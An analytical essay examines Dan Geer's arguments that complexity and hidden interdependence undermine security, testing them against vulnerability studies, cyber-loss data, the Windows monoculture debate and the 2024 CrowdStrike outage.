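# Dan Geer on complexity, the limits of prediction and the security of AI systems

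## Who Dan Geer is and why he calls complexity the enemy of security

Dan Geer is an American specialist in computer security and risk management. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, where he worked on Project Athena, a campus-wide computing system that began in 1983, then earned a doctorate in biostatistics at Harvard. For many years he was chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, and he later became a senior fellow there. He has testified before Congress five times and now runs a small farm in Tennessee, where his only telephone is a landline, according to *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, a Cipher Brief interview from the weeks after the November 2024 US election.

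Geer sets out his ideas mostly in speeches, columns and essays, and he returns to the same few themes. In *Three Speeches on Cybersecurity by Dan Geer*, Goldsmith (2014) recommended three talks that Geer gave within six months, to the National Security Agency, the RSA security conference and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. In the NSA talk, Geer defined security as "the absence of unmitigatable surprise". He also predicted that the most patient attackers would go after small, forgotten devices, a danger avoidable "only by damping dependence". In a column for USENIX (2017), an association of computing researchers and engineers, he wrote that he learned from his engineering training that a wrong problem statement leads people to solve a problem they do not have, and from his biostatistics training that all data has bias, which people can correct only imperfectly.

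Geer's best-known claim, that complexity is the enemy of security, relies on a few terms. Dependence means needing something else in order to work, and interdependence covers all such needs, direct and indirect. A clinic that buys its booking system from a small firm may never have heard of the data centre where that firm rents machines, yet the clinic can't book patients when the data centre loses power. If a second clinic uses a different firm that rents from the same data centre, both clinics fail on the same day, so their risks are correlated. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. Under the definition Geer adopts, a system is complex when its parts interact in many ways under local rules and no overall rule fixes the possible interactions.

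### From dependence to complexity

In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Geer joined these terms into a chain of reasoning, with the steps numbered below.

1. Risk comes from dependence. In Geer's words, "aggregate risk is a monotonically increasing function of aggregate dependence": the more a society needs things to work, the more it stands to lose.
2. Dependence is transitive. If A needs B and B needs C, then A needs C, and C's failure is a risk to A.
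3. These chains meet in shared parts, so the risks of people who have nothing to do with each other are correlated.
4. Complexity hides the chains.
5. People do not manage risks they cannot see.
6. Complexity is therefore the enemy of security.

The first premise is close to a definition, since Geer counts even a reliance on peace as dependence. Taken literally, it is too strong. A hospital that installs a backup generator becomes safer, even though it now also depends on the generator starting. Geer treats mitigation separately (one can give up a dependence or mitigate its risk), so the premise holds best when mitigation stays constant. The second premise needs a similar limit. The possibility of harm passes down the whole chain, but the harm can shrink at each link. For example, a supplier's bad week has little effect on a factory with a month of stock.

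Steps four and five are the main empirical claims. Complexity makes chains of dependence hard to trace but not always invisible, since an organisation can list what it relies on. In step five, someone who cannot estimate a risk might just as easily overestimate it. Geer expects underestimates because of a feedback loop: repairs make known failures rarer, people conclude from the longer quiet intervals that they are safe, and they come to depend on the system even more. He also links hidden correlation to rare, extreme losses, which is a separate argument with its own evidence.

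Geer did not originate the slogan or the definition of complexity. Schneier (1999), a cryptographer, wrote in *A Plea for Simplicity* that "the worst enemy of security is complexity", though his reasoning differed from Geer's. He argued that a product can work perfectly and still be insecure, so ordinary testing cannot show whether it is secure. Someone has to analyse it, and every added option, interface and interaction makes the analysis harder. He included interactions between systems, such as a rogue printer driver that compromises Windows NT. Geer published his short column under the slogan nine years later. The definition comes from Steven Johnson's book *Emergence* (2001), which Geer cites in a note to the 2018 essay. In the 2024 interview he seems to credit both the definition and the slogan to Nassim Taleb, the writer on extreme risk, but the essay cites Taleb for other sentences,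 about extremes, so Geer most likely misspoke.

Schneier's argument for the slogan implies that intricate programs should contain more flaws than simple ones, while Geer's implies that failures should keep hurting people who did not know they relied on the part that failed. That could happen even where every part is simple.

### Why systems keep growing

Engineers keep adding complexity despite its harms. Schneier blamed demand for features and the lack of any liability for insecure software. *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), summarises a more basic reason that the security researcher Thomas Dullien gave in a 2018 keynote. For most of history, a more complicated device cost more to build than a simpler one. Computing reversed this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other machine, and factories make general-purpose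 chips in such numbers that some cost pennies. A manufacturer who wants a simple controller therefore saves money by buying a very complicated chip and programming it to behave simply. Similarly, a huge general-purpose operating system is free, while a small one written for a single purpose, and perhaps safer, would be very expensive.

Counting votes is a simple job, but in a voting machine, for example, the counting program runs on top of an operating system, the software that starts it, and separate layers of code inside the processor and the disk drive. An attacker who controls any of these layers can substitute a false counting program, and an inspector who looks only at the top layer will find nothing wrong. Dullien's account also strengthens Geer's third premise. The cheap chip and the free operating system cost so little because everyone uses them, so the buyer takes on correlated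 risk along with the complexity.

Geer also wrote in the 2017 column that, as far as he could estimate, society was expanding its attack surface (the points where an attacker might get in) faster than its "collection of tools, practices, and colleagues". He granted that the tools, practices and people were all improving. His concern was the ratio of skill to challenge, which falls whenever the attack surface grows by a larger percentage each year than defensive capacity does. He compared this to a country whose harvests grow more slowly than its population. His claim about growth rates doesn't depend on whether complexity is harmful.

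Geer quantifies only one side of the ratio in the column, with his own estimate that the Internet of Things (networked sensors, appliances and other embedded devices) grows 35 percent a year. At that rate, the number of devices doubles about every 2.3 years. But device counts are a poor measure of attack surface, because a million identical thermostats with one flaw give defenders only one flaw to find but a million machines to repair. Confirming the claim would require counting reachable entry points over several years, weighting them by the harm a break-in could do, and comparing them with the number of flaws defenders find and fix, including fixes by automated tools that a count of staff would miss. Geer's estimate is a reasonable guess by an experienced observer.

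### Reused code

Programmers usually reuse some existing code, and Geer thinks they tend to choose code whose flaws are hard to find. He draws on work by the language-theoretic security group, or LangSec, researchers who study how programs interpret their input. He argues that the more a body of code can express, up to any computation a computer can perform, the more jobs it suits and the more likely programmers are to reuse it. Such code also has more possible behaviours, so a flaw is more likely to go unnoticed. Geer likens this pattern of reuse to adverse selection in medical care, where a pool of patients grows ever sicker. However, he says LangSec showed the link between expressiveness and reuse only "indirectly", and he gives no figures for it.

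*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) provides figures on a related claim, that reused code is dangerous because attackers already know it. The study covered 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages and more than 30,000 exploitable vulnerabilities. Clark and colleagues expected the easiest flaws to surface soon after release. Instead, 62 percent of the releases had a "honeymoon", meaning that the wait for the first publicly reported vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Releases built on older code had shorter honeymoons than those built on new code, and Clark and colleagues concluded that familiarity mattered much more than the quality of the software.

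That supports Geer's warning about reuse but complicates the slogan that complexity is the enemy of security. If attention and familiarity determine how fast people find flaws, then a list of known vulnerabilities partly reflects where people looked. Every study that compares complexity with reported flaws has this problem.

Code can also become more secure with age. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of these, 62 percent were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, though half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and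 added nine years of the Firefox browser, with 1,630 vulnerabilities. Both programs became more secure over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Geer cites the OpenBSD result as evidence that stable code under stable oversight can become free of flaws. The result is compatible with the honeymoon finding. Old code may have fewer flaws, but attackers may still find the remaining ones sooner because they are familiar with the code.

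### Does complex code have more vulnerabilities?

Researchers who test the slogan usually test Schneier's version, because they can count features of code. One common measure is cyclomatic complexity. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, defines it as the number of linearly independent paths through a program's source code, which increases with the number of branches and loops.

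Shin and Williams (2008) compared nine complexity measures with security problems in the part of Mozilla's software that runs JavaScript. The strongest correlation was a weak 0.30. In a companion paper, they used such measures to predict which parts of the same code were vulnerable. Their predictions raised few false alarms but missed many of the vulnerable parts. A larger study by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), examined 34 releases of Firefox and the 13,568 C files of a Linux kernel distributed by Red Hat. It used 28 measures of three kinds: how complex a file was, how often and how much programmers had changed it, and who had worked on it. At least 24 of the 28 differed in the expected direction between vulnerable files and the rest.

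Complexity did less well at predicting which files were vulnerable. Shin and colleagues tested whether a model could find 70 percent of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging no more than 25 percent of the others. Models built on complexity alone met this standard in more than half of 80 trials on Firefox and in none of 100 trials on the kernel. Models built on the history of changes, or on developer activity, passed more than half the time on both. Using the complexity models to choose files cut the lines of code an inspector had to read by 7 percent at best, compared with choosing files at random. Shin and colleagues called their complexity measures weak indicators of vulnerability.

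Other results are mixed. A review, *On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020), cites a positive correlation across 52 Firefox releases. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between the amount of new or changed code in each OpenBSD version and the number of flaws that code introduced. But only eight versions were old enough to include, and the correlation they measured was 0.53, so their test was too small to rule out a link.

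The most recent large study suggests that simple code metrics predict vulnerabilities, but only weakly. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied 224,533 functions (small self-contained units of code) from 755 open-source projects. About 6,000 of the functions were vulnerable. The researchers trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as loops, branches and memory operations. Its F1 score, which is high only when a classifier both finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms, was about 20 out of 100, against 4 for random guessing. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90 percent of that score. Since longer functions tend to have more variables, much of the classifier's success may come from the fact that more code has room for more mistakes.

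### Complexity that buys security

One objection is that many protections are themselves complicated. Encryption adds code to keep messages secret, and a sandbox adds code to confine a program so that a flaw in it cannot damage the rest of the machine. OpenBSD 2.4 added two pieces of encryption software, and its new and changed code later had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, five times the study's average. Ozment and Schechter warn that flaw hunters may have looked harder at security code. They add that more flaws of this kind need not mean a less secure system, because the system now does jobs it did not do before. For example, an operating system without encryption has no encryption bugs, but it sends passwords unencrypted. OpenBSD's developers also added tools to guard and randomise the use of memory. These make the remaining flaws less harmful, which a count of flaws does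 not measure.

The slogan is therefore false as a universal rule, but a weaker rule holds. Because a protective feature adds complexity, it has to prevent more harm than it introduces. Geer's account of dependence adds a second risk to weigh. In the 2024 interview he pointed out that every cryptocurrency relies on some cryptographic algorithm and would collapse all at once if that algorithm failed. Even a short, well-written encryption library adds a great deal of correlated risk if half the world adopts it.

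### Links that code metrics do not measure

This second kind of risk lies in the connections between systems, which most of Geer's argument also concerns. Weissberg and colleagues used counts taken within single functions, and Shin and colleagues used counts for files within one program. Weak correlations at those levels are little evidence about whether a clinic knows which data centre it relies on.

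In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features of Mozilla's code that correlated with vulnerabilities. They found no correlation with code complexity, but vulnerable components tended to share imports, the other pieces of code that a component draws on. Of 14 components that imported one particular file, 13 had needed security repairs. The study covered only one project, whose source code anyone could read.

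Outside a single project, connections are much harder to trace. In *Complexity Is the Enemy*, Geer (2008) used that year's financial crisis as his proof. Banks had built derivatives on other derivatives until nobody could see who carried the risk of home foreclosures. The crisis illustrates hidden links well, but it is a single case chosen after the event. Geer saw a similar problem in his own field. According to SemiWiki, a trade site for the chip industry, he told a LangSec meeting in 2015 that the boundaries of the Internet had become hard to establish. He said that many reachable machines had no entry in the Domain Name System, the Internet's directory of names, and that a complete test of which machines could reach which had long been impossible.

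To test his fourth and fifth premises directly, researchers could ask operators to list what they depend on and trace the actual dependencies independently. They could then check whether outages came disproportionately through links missing from the lists, and whether more complex systems had more of these missing links. Geer holds that nobody can estimate society's total dependence on digital systems, so by his own account such a test could cover only a limited part of it, such as one hospital group or one country's payment network.

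## Why he thinks the worst failures cannot be predicted

Geer defines security as the absence of unmitigatable surprise, which allows for surprises that someone has prepared for. By this definition, a hospital whose records system fails without warning is still secure if its staff can treat patients from paper charts. But preparations cost money, and a good forecast would show which ones are worth paying for. "What I want is to predict the future," Geer said in a 2015 keynote that Nussbaum quotes in *Dan Geer Keynote on “Intelligence” and His Remarkable Body of Work*. He wanted to prevent the failures he had no remedy for and repair the others quickly. He did not want zero failures, because that would probably mean overspending and people learn from failure.

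In *Why Speculate?*, Geer (2015) wrote that defenders desperately need prediction but that it is "impossible to do and increasingly so". He blamed fat tails and fast change, since new kinds of connected device keep altering what defenders have to protect. He also admitted that he kept making forecasts himself.

### How shared parts produce fat tails

A probability distribution has a fat tail when rare extreme events account for much of the total harm. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. About 10 firms fail in a typical year, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 17. Now suppose the firms never fail on their own but all rely on one component, which has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but all 1,000 firms fail together in about one year in 100, and none fail in the other years.

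A quiet record proves little in the second case. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the chance of 50 quiet years in a row is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent. An observer would need about 300 quiet years to rule out that risk with the usual 95 percent confidence, and no technology stays the same for that long.

Correlation fattens the tail whether or not anyone acknowledges it, so Geer is slightly off when he writes in his 2018 essay that unacknowledged correlations contribute to heavy tails "by definition". If all 1,000 firms knew about the shared component, its failure would still take them all down. But they could prepare for it, and an insurer would know not to treat them as 1,000 separate risks.

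### Two kinds of national risk

Geer thinks only two classes of cyber risk threaten a whole nation. One comes from services that have to be single points of failure because of what they do, such as the root of the Domain Name System. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, he gave the approach radars at Reagan National Airport as another example. Layered defences are the only way to protect such services, and he regards them as a question of how much a government will spend.

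The other class is cascade failure, in which a failure spreads from one part to others that depend on it. Geer also uses the term for computer worms, programs that make each machine they infect attack others. A cascade can start somewhere nobody thought important, so a government can't simply list the dangerous places and guard them.

Both classes concern systems that stop working or fall under an attacker's control, and large thefts fit them poorly. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) mention the breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed personal information, including background checks, on 21.5 million federal employees. The breach harmed national security without shutting down a service or spreading.

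### When spare copies help

Redundancy, or keeping spare copies of the same mechanism, works well against random faults. If three identical servers are each down 1 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are down together about one millionth of the time. But an attacker who knows a flaw in one can use it on all three, so the spares add almost no protection. Geer's remedy is diversity of mechanism, which means providing the same function in different ways that do not fail for the same reason.

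In his 2018 essay, Geer makes the stronger claim that redundancy adds risk when the opponent is intelligent. This is true of some designs. Three copies of a secret file give a thief three places to steal it from, and an attacker can use one captured machine to attack the other copies. In other designs, copies hinder the attacker. Suppose three machines each calculate a payment, and the bank pays only when at least two agree. An attacker who has stolen the password to only one machine can't change the payment. The machines should run different software, because the vote won't stop an attacker whose exploit works on all three.

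Geer extends the point to what he calls singleton technologies, which are so widely adopted that their failure affects everyone. The term covers standards as well as products. He cites KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 standard for securing Wi-Fi. Buying from several vendors gives little protection against a flaw in a standard they all follow.

### How quiet years raise the stakes

In Geer's feedback loop, people depend more on a system the longer it goes without failing, which also makes the eventual failure larger. If another 1,000 firms adopt the shared component in the earlier example because it has gone years without failing, the yearly chance of failure is still 1 percent, but the loss doubles.

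Geer uses the airline cockpit as his example, drawing on the journalist William Langewiesche's analysis of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Automation does the routine flying, so pilots get less practice, and then it leaves them with more to do in an emergency. The example is good evidence that people lose skills they no longer use. It doesn't show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, since automation may prevent many more crashes than it causes. Growing dependence isn't always a sign of false confidence either, because people also adopt technologies that are cheap or that their customers already use.

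### The 2003 warning about Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the argument about shared flaws to Microsoft. Windows then accounted for 94 percent of US sales of consumer client software, which made personal computers a monoculture, a population in which nearly every machine runs the same software. Geer and his colleagues pointed to two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, which had spread quickly because nearly all their targets had the same vulnerabilities. They accused Microsoft of tying its applications to Windows so tightly that users could not leave. Among other remedies, they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

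In the paper, Geer and colleagues also estimated that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code and that flaws grow in proportion to complexity. Code metrics correlate only weakly with vulnerabilities, which gives the estimate little support, but the argument about shared flaws doesn't depend on it.

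Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake over the paper. According to EDRi, a digital rights group, the company said he had released the paper without its approval.

Many of the replies concerned cost. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets to save money, even though one design defect could then ground every aircraft. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. These are good arguments against mixing systems within one company, but they are weaker against Geer's concern for society as a whole, since companies could each standardise on one system and still differ from one another. But there were few systems to choose from. Bradner (2004) doubted that anyone could name more than three for personal computers and called the monoculture warning "accurate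 but irrelevant".

Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. He also argued that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be less secure because an attacker can pick its weakest part. He still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he thought protecting the existing infrastructure was more important.

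A workshop for the US Air Force distinguished the attacks that uniformity prevents from those it makes worse. Its report, by Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University, appears in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Many attackers exploit badly configured machines, and uniformity helps defend against them because experts can design one safe configuration and install it everywhere. But it benefits attackers who exploit flaws in the software itself. For those attacks, the report recommended automated diversity, in which the computer randomly rearranges details such as where a program sits in memory, so that an exploit written for one machine will often fail on another.

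Microsoft added a form of this to Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek, in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), that he felt "total vindication". He was right that identical machines are dangerous, but Microsoft had reduced the danger without giving up any market share, which weakens the case for a 50 percent cap. The method also often turns a break-in into a crash, so it can't guarantee that a service keeps running.

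### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, millions of computers running CrowdStrike's security program Falcon crashed almost simultaneously, as charris recounts in *CrowdStrike*. The company had sent all its customers a routine change in its rule definitions, and 8.5 million machines went down, according to Gergely Orosz in *The biggest-ever global outage*. CrowdStrike's chief executive, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, said that the update was defective, that it did not affect Mac or Linux machines, and that nobody had attacked the company.

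The failure then spread to everyone who depended on those machines. Airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and emergency call systems, factories and courthouses lost service, as Raghavan and Schneier (2024) report in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, according to American Experiment's *Sign of the cyber times*.

The outage shows that Geer's rule that redundancy stops accidental cascades is incomplete. The outage was an accident, but a spare Windows machine that received the same update would have crashed too. Redundancy works when copies fail independently, and a bad update breaks every copy it reaches, whether or not anyone meant harm. A week later, in *It Is Time to Act*, Geer (2024) kept his distinction between accidents and attacks but added that "a jillion devices all alike offers no protection at all".

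In that article he asked for three things: no silent failures, ready-made and testable remedies for the failures people can detect, and a competition policy that stops any technology from becoming universal. Later that year, in the interview with The Cipher Brief, he said that anyone who uses automatic updates needs "at the very least" a way to return automatically to the previous version. Such a rollback would suit a failure like CrowdStrike's if it still works on a machine that cannot start normally. However, an attacker who can trigger a rollback can bring back a flaw that the update had fixed.

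Geer also said that automatic updates are probably a bad idea for some organisations, especially obvious targets, and that others should first try each update on an internal test bed. But delaying updates is also risky. *On the CrowdStrike Incident* points out that Falcon relies on very fast updates to counter new threats. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw for which a patch had existed for six months.

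The line "We've known for 20 years it was coming" appears above the 2024 article. Geer explained in the interview that he meant the growth of interdependence, which lets the failure of a seemingly small part bring down much larger ones. He foresaw this type of event, but not when it would happen, which company would cause it or how large it would be. The 2003 paper had concentrated on attackers rather than on a security company's mistake.

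The scale of the outage also complicates his view of market share. Even if there were only a billion computers in the world, the 8.5 million affected would be less than 1 percent of them. A product that is far from a monopoly can therefore cause a national emergency if major airlines and hospitals use it. A 50 percent cap on Windows in those industries might have reduced the damage, since other operating systems kept running, but the same cap on security products might never have applied to CrowdStrike.

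### Can the warning be wrong?

A critic could object that a warning without a date cannot be refuted. If no such outage had happened by 2024, Geer could have said that it was still coming. The objection is right about the warning alone, but his wider account could be tested against data. If it is right, a few events should cause most of the harm, and many of the largest should come through shared suppliers.

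Forecasters can also estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date. In September 2015, Edwards and colleagues gave a 9.8 percent chance that a US breach would expose at least 80 million records within a year, and a 25.7 percent chance within three years. Refuting such a forecast takes a long series of outcomes rather than a single one. If events with a forecast probability of 10 percent happen half the time, the model is wrong.

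The evidence for fat tails is strong. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) estimated a median loss of $108,000 per event and a mean of $16.8 million. More than nine events in ten therefore cost less than the average. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly fitted distributions with an infinite mean. Every real loss is finite, but under such a distribution the average of past losses never stabilizes, because new extreme losses keep raising it. An insurer who sets prices by that average may charge far too little.

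However, fat tails do not show that interdependence caused them. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the chance of a breach exposing at least V people's identities falls roughly as 1/V^0.7, so a breach ten times larger is only about five times rarer. They traced this partly to the sizes of the organisations involved. Edwards and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve, whose tail looks much the same, and they too suggested that a few very large companies hold more records, an explanation that requires no hidden links between companies.

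Events with several victims provide a better test of Geer's mechanism. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, including the CrowdStrike outage. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year. A power law was a plausible fit, and events ten times larger were only five to seven times rarer. At that rate, larger events add more to the expected total than smaller ones, as Geer's argument implies.

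Henderson and colleagues also estimated that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their period, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, should happen about once every 206 years. Geer's pessimism seems to rule out this kind of forecast, though this one gives a rate and no date. I would not rely on the 206-year figure, because it is extrapolated from five years of claims to an event far larger than any in them. It also depends on the future resembling the past, and a single decision by a government planning a cyberwar could change that. Geer noted in the 2024 interview that the reinsurer Munich Re was prepared to give up cyber insurance rather than cover cyberwar.

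### Are losses growing?

Fat tails make trends hard to see. Edwards and colleagues studied 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no growth in their size or frequency. The security company Symantec had reported a 493 percent rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but a later correction to one breach cut the figure to 282 percent. In simulations with no underlying trend, Edwards and colleagues saw a jump of 282 percent in 17.6 percent of year-to-year changes.

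More recently, Cyentia's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study*, which covers public records from 2008 to 2024, found that the median loss had risen 15-fold to almost $3 million. The chance of an incident rose sharply for small and midsize firms but fell for the very largest, and the biggest system intrusions now cost far less than they once did. The two studies are compatible, since the earlier one counted exposed records up to 2015 and Cyentia's measured financial losses over a longer period. The rising median shows that ordinary incidents have become more expensive, but not that extreme ones have.

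Evidence on shared suppliers is thinner. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* found that supply chain interruptions made up 15 percent of its large cyber claims by value in the first half of 2025, up from 6 percent in 2024. Geer would expect this increase, but half a year of one insurer's claims could easily reflect a single event.

### Preparing without a forecast

Geer's main alternative to forecasting is to ask what an organisation could survive. In a column, Geer (2014) borrowed the stress test that regulators use on banks. His sample scenario combined three simultaneous events: a quarter of all user machines need reinstalling, half of network bandwidth disappears for a sustained period, and one of the three largest cloud providers loses its customers' data. This test would show whether a company can withstand the failure of others, which ordinary security tests do not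 show because they examine what the company controls.

A stress test is only as good as its scenario. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane suggested that people might remember 2008 as the year stress-testing failed, because the banks' risk models had been "both very precise and very wrong". A company that bases its scenario on its own recent losses could repeat that mistake. Geer's sample scenario is more useful because it is much worse than anything that happens in an ordinary year.

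To pass such a test, a company usually has to be able to run in a reduced form. Geer's column mentions the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, which went back to taking manual imprints of credit cards while it investigated a data breach, so customers could still pay, though presumably more slowly.

In the 2018 essay, Geer makes the same case for whole countries. He wants an analog option that people can reach easily and use continuously, so that equipment and skills don't decay. He praises Massachusetts for requiring shops to accept cash, and he supported a Senate bill on running the most critical infrastructure with analog, disconnected methods. He argues that different manual methods rarely fail for the same reason. Most of them already exist, and rebuilding them once they were gone would cost more than any country could raise.

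He accepts that manual methods are often inefficient and that organizations can't justify keeping the skills on financial grounds. Keeping them probably takes more money and work than he implies when he calls the existing mechanisms "fully amortized". A hospital may have paid for its paper system long ago, but it still has to print forms, train new nurses to use them and accept slower work during every drill. Staff also have to copy the paper records back into the computer afterwards, and they make some errors. The expense and extra work are easier to justify where a few hours without service could kill people than where customers can wait a day.

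A fallback can also have hidden dependencies. A shop that accepts cash may have a till that needs the network, and its customers may get their cash from machines that need it too. The shop could find the problem with the till by trading for a day with the network unplugged, but finding the problem with the cash machines would take a wider exercise that included the banks.

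## Whether attackers have a lasting advantage

Fallbacks matter most if attackers will keep getting in, which Geer expects. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that "offense has a permanent structural advantage" and that complexity enhances it. He called this a conservative assumption, meaning a cautious one. In the 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, he said he believed attackers still had the advantage.

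Geer considers an arms race in which defenders outspend attackers on protective algorithms, and allows that a serious enough effort might cancel the attackers' advantage. The advantage is structural in the sense that defenders have to spend more than attackers just to stay level, and "permanent" means that they will always have to do so.

Geer said in the interview that if attackers have the advantage, he knows of no argument against "defending forward", which means disrupting opponents in their own networks before they strike. That goes too far, because such operations can provoke retaliation or hit the wrong party whoever has the advantage. A government that wrongly assumes attackers have the advantage could start unnecessary conflicts.

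### Why the openings keep coming

People usually argue that attackers have a lasting advantage because an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to close them all. If a system has 100 flaws and a defender has a 95 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all 100 is about 0.6 percent. But an attacker usually has more to do after getting in. An intruder who needs ten further steps, each with a 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, finishes unnoticed only about 35 percent of the time. The argument also assumes a fixed set of flaws, so it doesn't explain why the advantage would last.

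Geer's reasons mostly concern how new openings for attack appear. Once enough people adopt a technology, it becomes worth attacking. Stable code can lose its flaws over time, but companies compete by changing their products, so programmers keep adding new ones. Complexity then hides both the flaws and the dependencies. He adds that every security tool is dual-use, so attackers can use defenders' tools too. As further support, he says that defenders are "running out of ammunition", citing his work with Eric Jardine on their workload. He has separately argued that the attack surface grows faster than defensive capacity.

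These are better reasons to expect the advantage to last, but they depend on new code continuing to have many flaws. Dual use is weaker evidence, because a tool that finds flaws helps whoever runs it first, and a software maker can run it before anyone outside the company has seen the code.

### Three turning points

Geer dates the present contest between attackers and defenders from three events. In one, Microsoft included free internet networking software in Windows 95, which connected a system designed for one owner on a private network to a world "where every sociopath is your next-door neighbor". He writes that this created the security industry, though nobody noticed at the time.

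Around 2006, professionals replaced vandals and show-offs as the main attackers. A show-off publicises a new flaw, so defenders hear about it, but a professional keeps it secret and uses it against chosen targets. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report bugs and by hiring firms to analyse their software.

Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, tells a similar history but gives defenders more credit. He cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion of losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Microsoft then took 8,500 employees off Windows features for two months to improve security, and flaws that affected nearly every machine became less common. Defenders can evidently make progress, although here attackers responded by relying more on deception and stealth.

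The third event was the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The programs ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, came last against human teams soon afterwards. Geer concluded that automatic programs would soon provide a level of defence that had required human experts, but he declined to predict the consequences.

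### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

In the interview, Geer asked whether people with complete knowledge of their software would find that vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Suppose a company fixes 50 flaws a year and adds 10 new ones. It would clear a stock of 100 flaws in two and a half years, but a stock of 100,000 would take 2,500 years. If flaws are sparse, Geer says, money spent on finding them is well spent as long as new ones don't appear faster than old ones are fixed. If they are dense, he would not look for them at all, because the search wastes money and gives people a false idea of how safe they are.

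One way to estimate density is to see how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Suppose two teams working independently each find 50 flaws in the same program, and all its flaws are equally easy to find. If the program has 100 flaws, about 25 will be on both lists. If it has 100,000, the teams would have to repeat the exercise about 40 times to expect a single match. In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find those, so the overlap makes the total number of flaws look smaller than it is.

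Two studies from 2017 measured how often different parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15 to 20 percent of them had at least two discoverers within a year. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. RAND's exploits came from people who kept them secret and had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss, while *Taking Stock* used bug reports for products that many people search for flaws, such as Chrome and Android.

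At RAND's rate, an attacker with 20 secret exploits loses about one a year because other people discover the same flaws. This suggests that flaws were dense in 2017 compared with what searchers could find. However, searchers' discoveries overlap more as they search harder, which reveals a gap in Geer's advice. A program might contain 100,000 flaws of which attackers can find only 200. If defenders use the same tools to find and fix those 200, they make a real difference even though nearly all the flaws remain. Defenders therefore need to know how many flaws attackers can find, which may be far fewer than the total.

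### Repairing instead of preventing

If nobody can tell whether flaws are sparse or dense, Geer would plan for the worst and aim for instant recovery. His 2018 essay lists three strategies. A society can stop deploying new technology while it removes the risks it already has, which he calls the easiest course technically and the hardest politically. It can try to prevent all failures, driving the mean time between failures to infinity. Or it can drive the mean time to repair to zero, so that failures hardly matter.

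Preventing failures and repairing them faster can reduce downtime equally. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is down about 1 percent of the time. Cutting the repair to six minutes reduces that to 0.01 percent, and so does making failures a hundred times rarer. Repair has the practical advantage that a team can rehearse it without knowing which flaw the next attacker will use.

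But fast repair can't undo every kind of harm. Even if a hospital restores its appointment system in minutes, it can't retrieve the copies a thief has made of patient records. And if the repair doesn't remove the flaw that let the attacker in, the attacker can return.

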